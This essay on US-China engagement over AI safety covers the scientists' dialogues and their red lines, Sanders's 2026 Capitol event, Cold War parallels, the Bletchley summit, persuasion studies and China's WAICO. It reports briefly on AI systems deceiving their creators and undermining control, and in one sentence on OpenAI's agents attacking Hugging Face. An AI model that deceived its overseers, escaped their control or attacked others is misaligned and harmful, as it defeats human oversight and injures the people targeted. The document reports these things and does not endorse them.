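| Meeting | Some of the people who signed or took part | What the statement asked for |
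|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark | Registration of models above a certain capability, outside audits, and at least a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its creators, carries out cyberattacks or helps to build weapons of mass destruction |
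| Venice, September 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue, Fu, Mary Robinson (a former president of Ireland), Sam Bowman of Anthropic | International agreements for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on how to verify what developers and states claim |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Russell, Xue, Fu, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |

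The requests became more specific over time. The Venice statement, published in full in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those drawn up in Beijing. It also suggested that countries could enforce common standards by denying market access to those who ignore them. Such a rule could hurt Chinese exporters as much as American ones, so it is not obviously Chinese advocacy. The Shanghai statement concentrated on deception, citing evidence that some systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

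Mostly the same people came from China each time. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the first three statements. Xue and Fu, a former vice foreign minister, signed in both Beijing and Venice. Readers who see that "Western and Chinese scientists" agree may imagine a much wider group.

Scientists from the two countries have continued to meet in other settings. In May 2026, Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include a member of Japan's government safety institute and researchers from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei, which has been on the US export blacklist since 2019.

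### Influence in Beijing, or coincidence

Supporters of these dialogues hope the meetings strengthen the Chinese experts who take catastrophic risk seriously. The events of 2024 seem to fit that hope. Scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing in March, Xi Jinping wrote a warm letter to Yao in June, and in July the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety.

But the order of events proves little. Xi's letter marked the 20th anniversary of Yao's move to Tsinghua and praised his teaching and research. In October 2018, five years before the first dialogue, Xi had told a Politburo study session that China should study and prevent the risks of AI and keep the technology safe and controllable. A national expert committee that Xue chairs published principles for AI governance in 2019, which also called for AI to be controllable.

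Scientists' existing influence may also have helped get them invited to the dialogues. Xue, Zeng and Fu already had access to officials, and this was presumably one reason the organizers wanted them. A study that found dialogue participants on important committees would therefore have to check who had been on those committees before joining the dialogues. The dialogues' effect would be easier to see in younger signatories, such as Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at Peking University who signed in Beijing and Venice. If researchers like Yang later received more requests from ministries than equally accomplished colleagues who had not taken part, some of the difference could be attributed to the dialogues.

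A closer match came in September 2024, when China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed loss of human control among the future risks. Loss of control had been central to the Beijing statement six months earlier, but it had also come up at the Bletchley Park summit, where China signed the declaration, and in a great deal of published research that the framework's drafters could read. When the Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025, the lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who had signed none of the first three statements.

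The best evidence that the dialogues benefit scientists is that officials came to hear the results. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organizers. In Shanghai they again met senior officials, along with technology executives. Yao could probably have met these officials alone, but not with Hinton and Bengio there to make the same argument. The dialogues therefore gave him a real gain in access, though the account comes from the organizers, and an official can show enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything.

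The dialogues probably helped some already prominent experts argue their case more persuasively. There is no good evidence that the dialogues changed a Chinese rule. Foreign governments may have done more for these experts by founding the safety institutes that inspired CnAISDA.

### Bernie Sanders's Chinese guests

On April 29, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, held a public discussion at the Capitol on the risk that AI could escape human control. His office announced the event in *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, promising "leading AI scientists from the U.S. and China". The guests were Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue and Zeng. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that Xue and Zeng joined online from China.

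All four agreed that Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Zeng said that nobody yet had scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and that perfectly safe AI might be mathematically impossible. He also wanted scientists to keep "a very independent role" and speak from science rather than for their own benefit, according to the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China.

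Xue described international efforts as fragmented. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quoted Xue's objection to the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China. Xue acknowledged that the two countries were rivals but proposed "safe zones" in which their scientists could develop safety standards and technology together. Xue added that both countries should help poorer ones obtain AI. China had sponsored a United Nations resolution on that subject in 2024, so Xue's opinion on this point was hard to distinguish from Beijing's.

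Xue sounded most like an official when Sanders asked how China regulates AI. He said the government issues rules quickly and corrects them later, cooperates with companies, and uses heavy punishment sparingly. He admitted to "weaknesses and problems here and there" but considered the system balanced. Sanders had opened the evening by mentioning fears that AI could analyze every email and phone call. In the remarks that Pekingnology transcribed, neither Chinese guest discussed police surveillance or political censorship.

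Criticism had begun before the event. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Fox News called the guests "Chinese AI governance officials" and quoted Republican congressman Pat Harrigan, who complained that Sanders wanted to give China a seat at the table. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* described them as "CCP-backed academics" and pointed out that Tsinghua does research for China's military.

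Joe Grogan, a former adviser to President Trump, wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that many people thought the guests' presence served to "legitimize China’s AI playbook". *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), by Michael Rosen in the Washington Examiner, put the word "experts" in quotation marks and compared the invitation to asking foxes about henhouses. Rosen also suggested that Beijing was orchestrating opposition to American data centers through Sanders, but gave no evidence that Beijing had directed him. Sanders had announced a bill to pause data center construction in March, a month before the discussion.

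Xue and Zeng do have ties to the state. Xue chairs the expert committee on AI governance, which the Ministry of Science and Technology backs, and Zeng is a member. Fox News noted that Xue had also helped establish a national AI safety body. But Sanders told the audience about the committee when introducing them, and an adviser who drafts principles doesn't have the power of a minister or a "czar". Sanders's label was also inexact, since Xue has spent a career on science and technology policy and is not a computer scientist. Calling them both academics who advise the government would have been more accurate.

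According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders told critics that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. This is a good reply to people who oppose all contact, but it does not answer Grogan, because a meeting between presidents could also legitimize China's AI policy.

The event's effect on American opinion was probably small. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that the audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists. Many conservatives will have first heard Xue and Zeng described as Communist officials. The event also drew criticism of Sanders. Crooks and Liars (2026), a left-wing blog, quoted Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, attacking "America Last Senator Sanders" for a history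 of embracing communism.

The discussion also did not bring about the official talks that followed. On May 11, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* recalled the scientists' warnings and welcomed the news that Trump and Xi would discuss AI risks. But Sanders had already told the audience in April that the subject was apparently on the summit's agenda. After Bessent's talks with He Lifeng in September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to continue talks on AI safety. Holding such talks was consistent with Bessent's earlier complaint, which was about foreigners shaping American rules.

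At home, Xue's institute presented the event favorably. Its account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), describes a "joint warning" from leading scholars of both countries, although the four had answered a senator's questions one by one. It leaves out the American criticism and doesn't mention that Xue spoke from China. It also says Xue proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, but neither proposal appears in the transcribed remarks. The institute clearly expected to impress its readers, but an article on its own website is not evidence that any official in Beijing listened to Xue more afterward.

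### Pugwash

Scientists who met across the Cold War divide faced many of the same accusations. In July 1957, 22 of them from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. This became a regular series of meetings, the Pugwash Conferences, which people attended as individuals.

The rule meant different things for Soviet and Western participants. The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the Soviet participants, with the Party's approval. Alexander Topchiev, who led them in the early years, was one of the Academy's most senior administrators. A later leader, Mikhail Millionshchikov, also chaired the parliament of the Russian republic. Western participants could criticize their own governments in public, and often did, but some had close ties to government. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and joined President Kennedy's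 White House a few weeks later.

Soviet participants' links to their government made it harder to know what they really thought, but easier for them to deliver a message. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The two governments never agreed on the number of inspections, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Still, a specific proposal had gone from a scientists' meeting to a letter from Khrushchev in less than four months. This is much better evidence of influence than anything yet known about the AI red lines agreed in Beijing.

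Some Western participants lost standing at home. In 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff study that described the Pugwash conferences as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda and the Western scientists as naive. British officials at first regarded Pugwash as a Communist front, but within a few years they were trying to get their own advisers invited. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organization from London, worked under this suspicion for years. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

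### The Academy and Andrei Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist most willing to criticize the government, was missing from the delegations sent abroad. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before becoming the country's best-known dissident, and the authorities did not let him travel to the West until 1988. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, they banished him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

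The US National Academy of Sciences elected Sakharov a foreign associate in 1973. In February 1980 its council suspended joint symposia with the Soviet Academy for six months, and it later extended the suspension. Individual scientists could still make exchange visits. The Americans wanted to deny the Soviet Academy the prestige of joint events while defending one of that academy's own members. The Soviet Academy was an awkward target because it never expelled Sakharov, though some of its leading members signed public attacks on him.

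Sakharov remained in Gorky for almost seven years. The two academies signed a new exchange agreement in April 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow that December. The Americans therefore restored the Soviet Academy's standing before they got the release they wanted. Gorbachev's wider reforms explain that release better than the suspension does.

Foreign scientists may have protected Sakharov from worse treatment. In September 1973, during a press campaign against Sakharov, Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, warned the Soviet Academy that further harassment would endanger scientific exchanges. The campaign soon died down, but Western politicians were also protesting, so this can't be credited to Handler's warning alone.

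From 1981, while symposia were still suspended, the American academy's committee on arms control met privately with Soviet scientists. A public symposium brings far more prestige to the academy that co-hosts it than a closed discussion of missile numbers does. Organizers of AI dialogues could likewise suspend public events but continue private talks if the head of a Chinese institute joined in punishing a colleague.

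### Lao Dongyan and the missing critics

In 2019, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticized the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway. She later warned that mass data collection and a proposed national internet ID would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. Wang reports that the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and that state media attacked her.

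Lao works at the same university as Xue and Yao, so knowing that someone is a professor at Tsinghua reveals little about their opinions. The state tolerates some opinions much more than others. Yao can warn that AI might deceive and escape its makers, and still receive a letter from Xi. Wang notes that Chinese people can also complain about scams and losing their jobs to AI, especially if they present their concerns as part of responsible governance. Objecting to the government's own use of AI is much riskier.

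The effect on a dialogue can be large. Suppose 30 of 100 Chinese experts on AI consider police surveillance the greatest danger, but none of the 30 can get permission to attend a workshop or would dare to raise the subject there. Ten of the others attend and discuss accidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Even if all ten are sincere, the foreign participants could go home believing that Chinese experts don't worry about surveillance. If the organizers then announce what "Chinese scientists" think, those ten gain recognition as spokesmen for their profession, a status Lao has no way to obtain.

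Wang also argues that, in official negotiations, treating Beijing's stated priorities as the full range of China's concerns "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices". The danger is smaller at a technical workshop. People who want to compare tests for biological weapons need someone who has run such tests. A critic of facial recognition would not normally be invited in any country, and canceling the workshop would not restore Lao's account.

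Most of the harm therefore comes from how organizers describe the participants. They can name a statement's signatories instead of attributing it to Chinese scientists in general, and list the subjects the meeting did not cover. Inviting someone in Lao's position might expose her to further punishment, so organizers should ask her privately first. Citing work she has already published carries less risk and would show foreign readers that a Chinese expert disagrees.

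## How other countries and foreign publics read the contact

Very few people abroad will read a statement by AI scientists, but some of those readers decide which country's AI their government uses, whose rules it copies, or whether their ministers should talk to Beijing at all. A digital minister in Nairobi, a newspaper reader in Lima and a member of parliament in London could draw quite different conclusions from the same photograph of Chinese officials at a British AI summit.

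A minister in Nairobi choosing a model for a public chatbot would want to know what it costs, how well it handles Swahili, and whether a Chinese one would annoy Western donors. A photograph of Western and Chinese officials meeting about AI safety would help only with the donors. If an American diplomat complained, the minister could reply that Western governments deal with China on AI too. That would make the Chinese model easier to choose, but it wouldn't improve the minister's opinion of it.

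The reader in Lima may know little about AI policy and, if a Peruvian newspaper prints the photograph, could take it as a sign that other countries respect China's AI work. The member of parliament already has views on China and will probably treat the invitation as evidence about the British government. A loyal backbencher may come to accept dealing with Beijing, while a critic may conclude that the prime minister has become too lenient toward China.

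### The Bletchley invitation

In September 2023, Britons learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later. Soon after the news broke, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations", HuffPost UK reported.

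The objectors disagreed about what was wrong with welcoming China to the summit. Liz Truss wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" by the welcome for a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions", City AM reported. She thought the government should have followed its 2020 decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. She also wanted Britain to work with its allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Her objections would apply even if the summit changed nobody's opinion of China.

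Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, worried about how Sunak's invitation to China would make Britain look. He thought it "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", according to Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*.

Air Street Press came closest to predicting an effect on third countries. Its essay used the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards, as a warning. China had used Huawei to promote a new internet protocol there, with support from Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The protocol would let network operators read and block what people send. Air Street Press expected China to push AI rules in a similar direction and wanted democracies to agree among themselves first. But it acknowledged that democracies had blocked many of China's efforts.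 China's seat had not made its protocol acceptable to most members, and the democracies could oppose it effectively because they had seats too.

Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who usually wanted a tougher policy on China, shared the concern about third countries but called the invitation "broadly good news". He expected a contest between open and closed approaches to AI for "countries in the middle", such as India and those in the Middle East and South America. He accepted that China might watch what others did and then go its own way, but he didn't want to shut it out before the conversation had started.

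A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak replied to the critics in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), arguing that no strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative in the preparations, wrote that the conversation had to include countries with which Britain had "profound differences", according to PoliticsHome. Both men defended China's invitation on the basis of its capabilities, and their remarks gave foreign officials no reason to think that Britain approved of how China governs.

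The British government also limited China's part in the summit. It invited Chinese officials to the first day but kept the second for countries it considered like-minded. Ten countries, including Britain, the United States and major European states, signed a separate paper on testing AI models, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. Britain therefore accepted that China should help discuss the dangers, but did not accept it as a partner in testing unreleased models.

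China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the AI Safety Summit. South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that Wu offered more collaboration on an international "governance framework". China then signed the summit's declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They also affirmed the need to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms.

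The declaration mentions neither surveillance nor censorship, and it allows countries' approaches to differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Beijing likes such wording, but governments that want to avoid strict regulation like it too, so it is weak evidence that China shaped the text.

After the summit, Sunak recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that some people had said Britain shouldn't invite China and others that it could never get an agreement. "Both were wrong," he said. China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it didn't disprove Truss's prediction that China would ignore whatever it agreed to. That prediction is hard to test because the declaration contains so few specific promises.

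### What changed after the summit

The invitation can't have made China more acceptable to many British voters. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged that Sunak had survived the controversy over China's attendance, but that voters were unlikely to notice the summit's successes. Members of parliament took more notice, and the invitation did not stop the government from confronting Beijing. In March 2024 Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, accused Chinese state-linked hackers of attacking Britain's Electoral Commission and targeting MPs, and announced sanctions on two people and a company. Five months earlier he had told reporters that he expected Chinese officials to come to Bletchley.

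The intergovernmental dialogue on AI that Britain and China later held is a better example for critics. British officials may have found it easier to propose because they had already hosted a Chinese vice-minister at Bletchley. But the government Britain elected in July 2024 wanted closer economic ties with China generally, and it could well have started such a dialogue anyway.

Other governments seem to have been more impressed by Britain as host than by China's presence. The Carnegie Endowment notes that South Korea and France organized summits on the British model and that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the blueprint for institutes elsewhere. China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the final statement while Britain and the United States refused. A diplomat from a small country might reasonably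 have left Paris thinking that China was the more cooperative power, but the British and American refusals would be enough to explain that impression without the 2023 invitation to China.

### The 19-country experiment

Chinese messages can change foreign opinion a great deal under the right conditions. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested real videos that Chinese and American government media had aimed at foreign audiences. They recruited 6,276 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Mexico, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Australia and Britain. Participants watched two Chinese videos, two American ones, one of each, or two nature videos, then said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American style of political and economic system for their own country.

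A member of the research team gave the main results in The Diplomat's *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally*:

| Preferred the Chinese system | After nature videos | After two Chinese videos | After one Chinese and one American video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 16% | 54% | 32% |
| Economic | 30% | 58% | 40% |

The Chinese videos worked mainly by persuading people that China's government delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. They were most effective in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

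After watching a video from each side, though, about two thirds of participants still preferred the American political system. The size of that shift toward China is also uncertain. Stanford SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, puts it at 6 percentage points, but The Diplomat's figures imply 16. Results for individual countries are rough too, because each country had an average of only 330 participants, split into four groups of about 83.

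The participants answered immediately after watching, so the experiment did not measure whether their preferences lasted. They also had no choice about what to watch. According to earlier work described in *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), Chinese state television has to compete with football and soap operas outside an experiment, and the people it would persuade most are the least likely to choose it.

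Incerti and colleagues built a copy of the TikTok app and asked about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Most could skip videos, as on the real app. Some feeds contained videos from Chinese state media, others contained videos by influencers who praise China, and the rest had neither. Each extra minute of state media made people less favorable to China by about 0.05 points on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of influencer videos made them more favorable by about 0.1 points. The most effective influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state videos that reduced favorability the most criticized the United States or displayed Chinese power.

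This contrast matters for predicting how foreigners would react to safety talks. A Chinese official who used a summit to denounce chip controls might put off an American audience that would have enjoyed a tour of Shanghai. Incerti and colleagues also found no significant difference between Chinese influencers and American or European ones. In this experiment, a Western speaker apparently did not make praise of China more convincing, contrary to what critics of engagement often assume. However, a Turing Award winner has authority that a travel influencer lacks, so the result does not settle how audiences would respond to praise from a famous scientist.

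### When a foreign leader comes to visit

Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush studied real visits by foreign leaders, using Gallup polls that happened to be under way when the leaders arrived. According to a summary from Dartmouth, Horiuchi's university, they examined 86 visits by 15 leaders from nine countries, including China, between 2008 and 2018. They compared people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 in all. Since Gallup had not planned its interviews around the visits, the two groups should have differed mainly in whether they could have seen news of the visit.

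Approval of the visiting leader's performance rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points and stayed higher for up to about 20 days. This is a sizable change for one trip, since foreign leaders' approval normally moves by about 5.5 points in a year. The increase was up to twice as large for leaders in their first year as for those in office for five years or more. Leaders from militarily stronger countries did not generally gain more, although there was some sign of a larger effect where the imbalance was extreme.

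News coverage was essential. Goldsmith and colleagues found no effect for the 17 visits where they could not confirm that local media had covered any public events. The effect was larger when they excluded 30 visits that coincided with a multilateral meeting, presumably because the press at those meetings divided its attention among many guests.

These findings suggest a small effect for Bletchley and almost none for a workshop. Xi did not come to Bletchley, and Wu shared the stage with the US vice president, the president of the European Commission and Elon Musk. A workshop with a private guest list is similar to the visits that got no news coverage. Goldsmith and colleagues measured approval of a leader's performance, which is not quite the same as accepting a government as legitimate. A Dane can think a foreign president is doing a good job and still object to how that president came to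 power.

Both studies tested stronger appeals to the public than AI safety talks make. The videos in the 19-country experiment directly praised China's system, and participants had to watch them. The visiting leaders in the other study laid wreaths, held joint press conferences and attended dinners, partly to win over the public. A session on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't praise a political system or try to win over the public, and its participants usually hope the press will stay away.

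In the 19-country experiment, claims about competence did persuade people, and safety work is good material for such claims. One risk for critics to watch for is that Chinese state media could make a skillful film of Western scientists admiring Chinese laboratories, show it widely in Africa and Latin America, and change some minds.

### Silence and consent

Human rights groups worry that talks will give foreigners a false picture of what Chinese people want. On July 2, 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed to cooperate on AI, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) warned against treating the lack of open protest about AI in China as a sign that the public agrees with the government. It urged policymakers to be cautious about cooperation and not to ignore censorship, surveillance and repression for the sake of an agreement.

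The Foundation based its statement on Wang's article about China's AI debate. The article cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang accepts that many Chinese people find AI useful, but warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because the state censors criticism and has dismantled the independent groups that might organize it. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, for example, police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and the public never learned what happened to him.

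Part of this objection concerns moral legitimacy. If a government's authority depends on its citizens' consent, then silence enforced by the police can't count as consent, whatever foreign opinion polls show. Talks can make foreigners more or less likely to overlook this problem, but they can't make the Chinese government's use of AI more or less justified in this sense.

The rest is a forecast about what foreigners will believe. In Washington, many companies, unions and campaign groups argue about AI in public, while China's negotiators arrive with a single position, and a busy senator might conclude that the Chinese public agrees with it. This is plausible, but the Foundation's statement includes no evidence that it has happened. A researcher could test it fairly cheaply by surveying a group of Americans, showing some of them a news report about the talks, and asking them all what share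 of Chinese people they think supports their government's AI policy.

The talks could also have the opposite effect by prompting critics to speak out and journalists to pay attention. Wang wrote about censorship in response to the Trump-Xi summit, and the Foundation then spread the argument further. Neither asked governments to stop talking, and Wang considers some cooperation necessary because of the dangers of military escalation, cyberattacks and loss of control.

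### Whether criticism continues

Supporters of engagement reply that a government can openly criticize China while talking to it about AI. Britain did this in 2023. The month Cleverly confirmed the Bletchley invitation, Sunak said he had told China's premier, Li Qiang, that attempts to undermine British democracy were "completely unacceptable", according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. On October 18, two weeks before the summit, Britain's UN representative read out a statement by 51 countries condemning abuses in Xinjiang. Britain supported another such statement a year later.

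Sunak did keep criticism of China out of the summit. Neither of his speeches on AI that autumn mentioned Xinjiang or Chinese surveillance, even though one defended China's invitation against critics who had just raised the subject. Hosts generally avoid insulting their guests, and a foreigner who followed only the summit would have heard very little about repression. The reply therefore works only for audiences who also hear the criticism elsewhere.

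Norway is a clear case of a country accepting limits on its criticism of China to regain normal contact. In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which is independent of the government, gave the Peace Prize to the imprisoned Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo, and Beijing froze political relations with Norway. The two governments restored relations in December 2016 with a joint statement in which Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests".

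The two cases differ in what the engaging side had to give up. China came to Bletchley without Britain publicly promising to keep quiet, whereas Norway badly wanted to sell salmon and sign a trade agreement, which gave Beijing leverage. AI safety talks are more like Bletchley as long as both sides want them for their own protection. An organizer who agrees never to mention surveillance in order to keep a Chinese delegation moves closer to Norway's position.

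A government's silence is harder to detect than a written promise. One could count how often its ministers raised Xinjiang in the year before a dialogue began and in the year after, then compare the change with the change in similar countries that held no dialogue. If ministers raised it less often only in the country that held the dialogue, that would support the Human Rights Foundation's fear, unless a trade negotiation had started at the same time.

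### Beijing's own offer to third countries

China has presented itself as a leader on AI without waiting for Western invitations. In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that emphasized respect for national sovereignty. In July 2025, while official AI talks with the United States were suspended, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai a year later.

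AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders of WAICO, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries joined soon afterward, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Fudan University (2026) reported that Iran, Vietnam, Sudan, Tanzania and Georgia were among those that signed on July 31. No major Western democracy belongs to WAICO.

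At the opening, Xi called the organization an answer to the call of the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quoted António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying that every nation needed a seat at the table. Guterres's attendance would surely have done more to reassure a government in Africa or Asia about joining than the guest list of a scientists' workshop.

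AsiaOne and Xinhua name ten founders of the organization besides China, and only Brazil and Indonesia had been at Bletchley. One might expect more of the founders to have attended if seeing China accepted there had drawn countries toward it. The comparison is crude, because Britain was unlikely to invite Belarus or Cuba in the first place, but it suggests that existing ties to Beijing and an interest in what the organization offers explain membership better than anything Britain did.

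Access to technology is a large part of the offer. In *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, a column in a Pakistani newspaper, Khalid (2026) welcomed WAICO as a way for poorer countries to gain computing power and more control over their own AI. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) interpreted this as criticism of American chip controls.

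Chinese developers also release many of their best models openly, so anyone can download, modify and run them. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for more than half of the world's token use in February 2026, and attributes their appeal partly to low cost. A start-up in Kampala can download Alibaba's Qwen model for free whether or not British scientists attended a workshop in Beijing.

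These models can spread Beijing's opinions without first improving Beijing's image. Wang gives the example of a Ugandan chatbot, adapted from Qwen, that repeated China's preferred accounts of itself and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Many of its users presumably don't know that a Chinese company made the underlying model. This may be a more serious problem than a photograph from a summit, and canceling safety talks would not address it. Talks might help slightly if they led to tests of how models handle political questions.

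American companies have sometimes strengthened the case for Chinese AI. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council about an attack on his company by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. His team had tried to use closed American models for its defense, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model. Officials from any country worried about cyberattacks would have seen this as a practical reason to consider Chinese AI.

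Western engagement probably helps Xi most when he wants to look responsible. On September 24, beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Roytburg argues that such language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. The setting gave Xi a larger audience than a conference in Shanghai would have. But Trump had told the UN General Assembly two days earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Xi would have benefited from the contrast with that position without going to Washington.

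Excluding China can also help it recruit other countries. Chinese officials regularly accuse Western countries of using their technological lead to keep others out. China's consul general in Yekaterinburg, for example, described a technological "moat" in an October 2025 article for a Russian outlet. A safety club that admitted only rich democracies would make this accusation easier to believe. Inviting China to talks would not end the accusation, because the chip controls and the closed American models would remain.

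Western engagement with China is most likely to affect governments that want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Indonesia, for example, might hesitate to join a Chinese-led body if every American ally refused to discuss AI with China, and might hesitate less once the US Treasury secretary was doing so. If engagement has this effect, officials in such countries will probably cite the US-China talks when they defend their membership at home or to American diplomats. Pakistan's foreign minister made a different argument at the Security Council, that safety rules should not deny poorer countries technology, and could have made it even if Washington and Beijing had never discussed AI.

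## Whether a rival great power gains status from being engaged

China already has the world's second-largest economy, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and several leading AI developers. Anyone who claims that AI talks would raise its status has to explain what status it still lacks. The most plausible answer is public acceptance as an equal by the United States, the only country that ranks above it.

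### How a state gets its rank

Status depends on what governments believe about one another's beliefs. Officials in Brazil may admire China, but that does little for China's rank unless officials in Kenya and Germany know that Brazil and others admire it. Secret contact therefore has little effect. Other governments may change their ranking if a president flies to a rival's capital and publicly asks its leader for advice, but they have no reason to change it if the president asks in a phone call they never hear about.

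The clearest sign of a state's high status is deference, meaning that other states adjust their conduct to suit it. They might consult it before imposing sanctions, or drop a candidate for a UN post because it objects. Unlike missiles or AI models, which a state can build by itself, deference has to come from other states.

Some kinds of status are more competitive than others. Only one country can have the largest economy, for example, but the recognized nuclear powers could admit a new member without expelling an old one, although each addition would make membership less special.

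Attention from a high-ranking state also confers more status. Political scientists, including Jonathan Renshon, have measured states' rank from the network of embassies they keep in one another's capitals. One such measure resembles Google's original method of ranking web pages. Each state that sends an embassy adds s/n to its host's score, where s is the sender's own score and n is the number of embassies it maintains.

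Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading power has a status score of 90, divided equally among the 150 countries that host its embassies. Each host gets 0.6 points. A middling state with a score of 12 and 20 embassies also gives each host 0.6. The leading power's embassy confers no more status than the middling state's because nearly every country hosts one. But if the leading power held a regular dialogue with only one partner, the same arithmetic would give that partner all 90 points.

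Reputations follow this formula only roughly, but it explains why a government might care about a meeting's format as well as its subject. An exclusive dialogue with Washington should raise China's status more than a seat among 28 countries at Bletchley Park.

### A weak state and an established power

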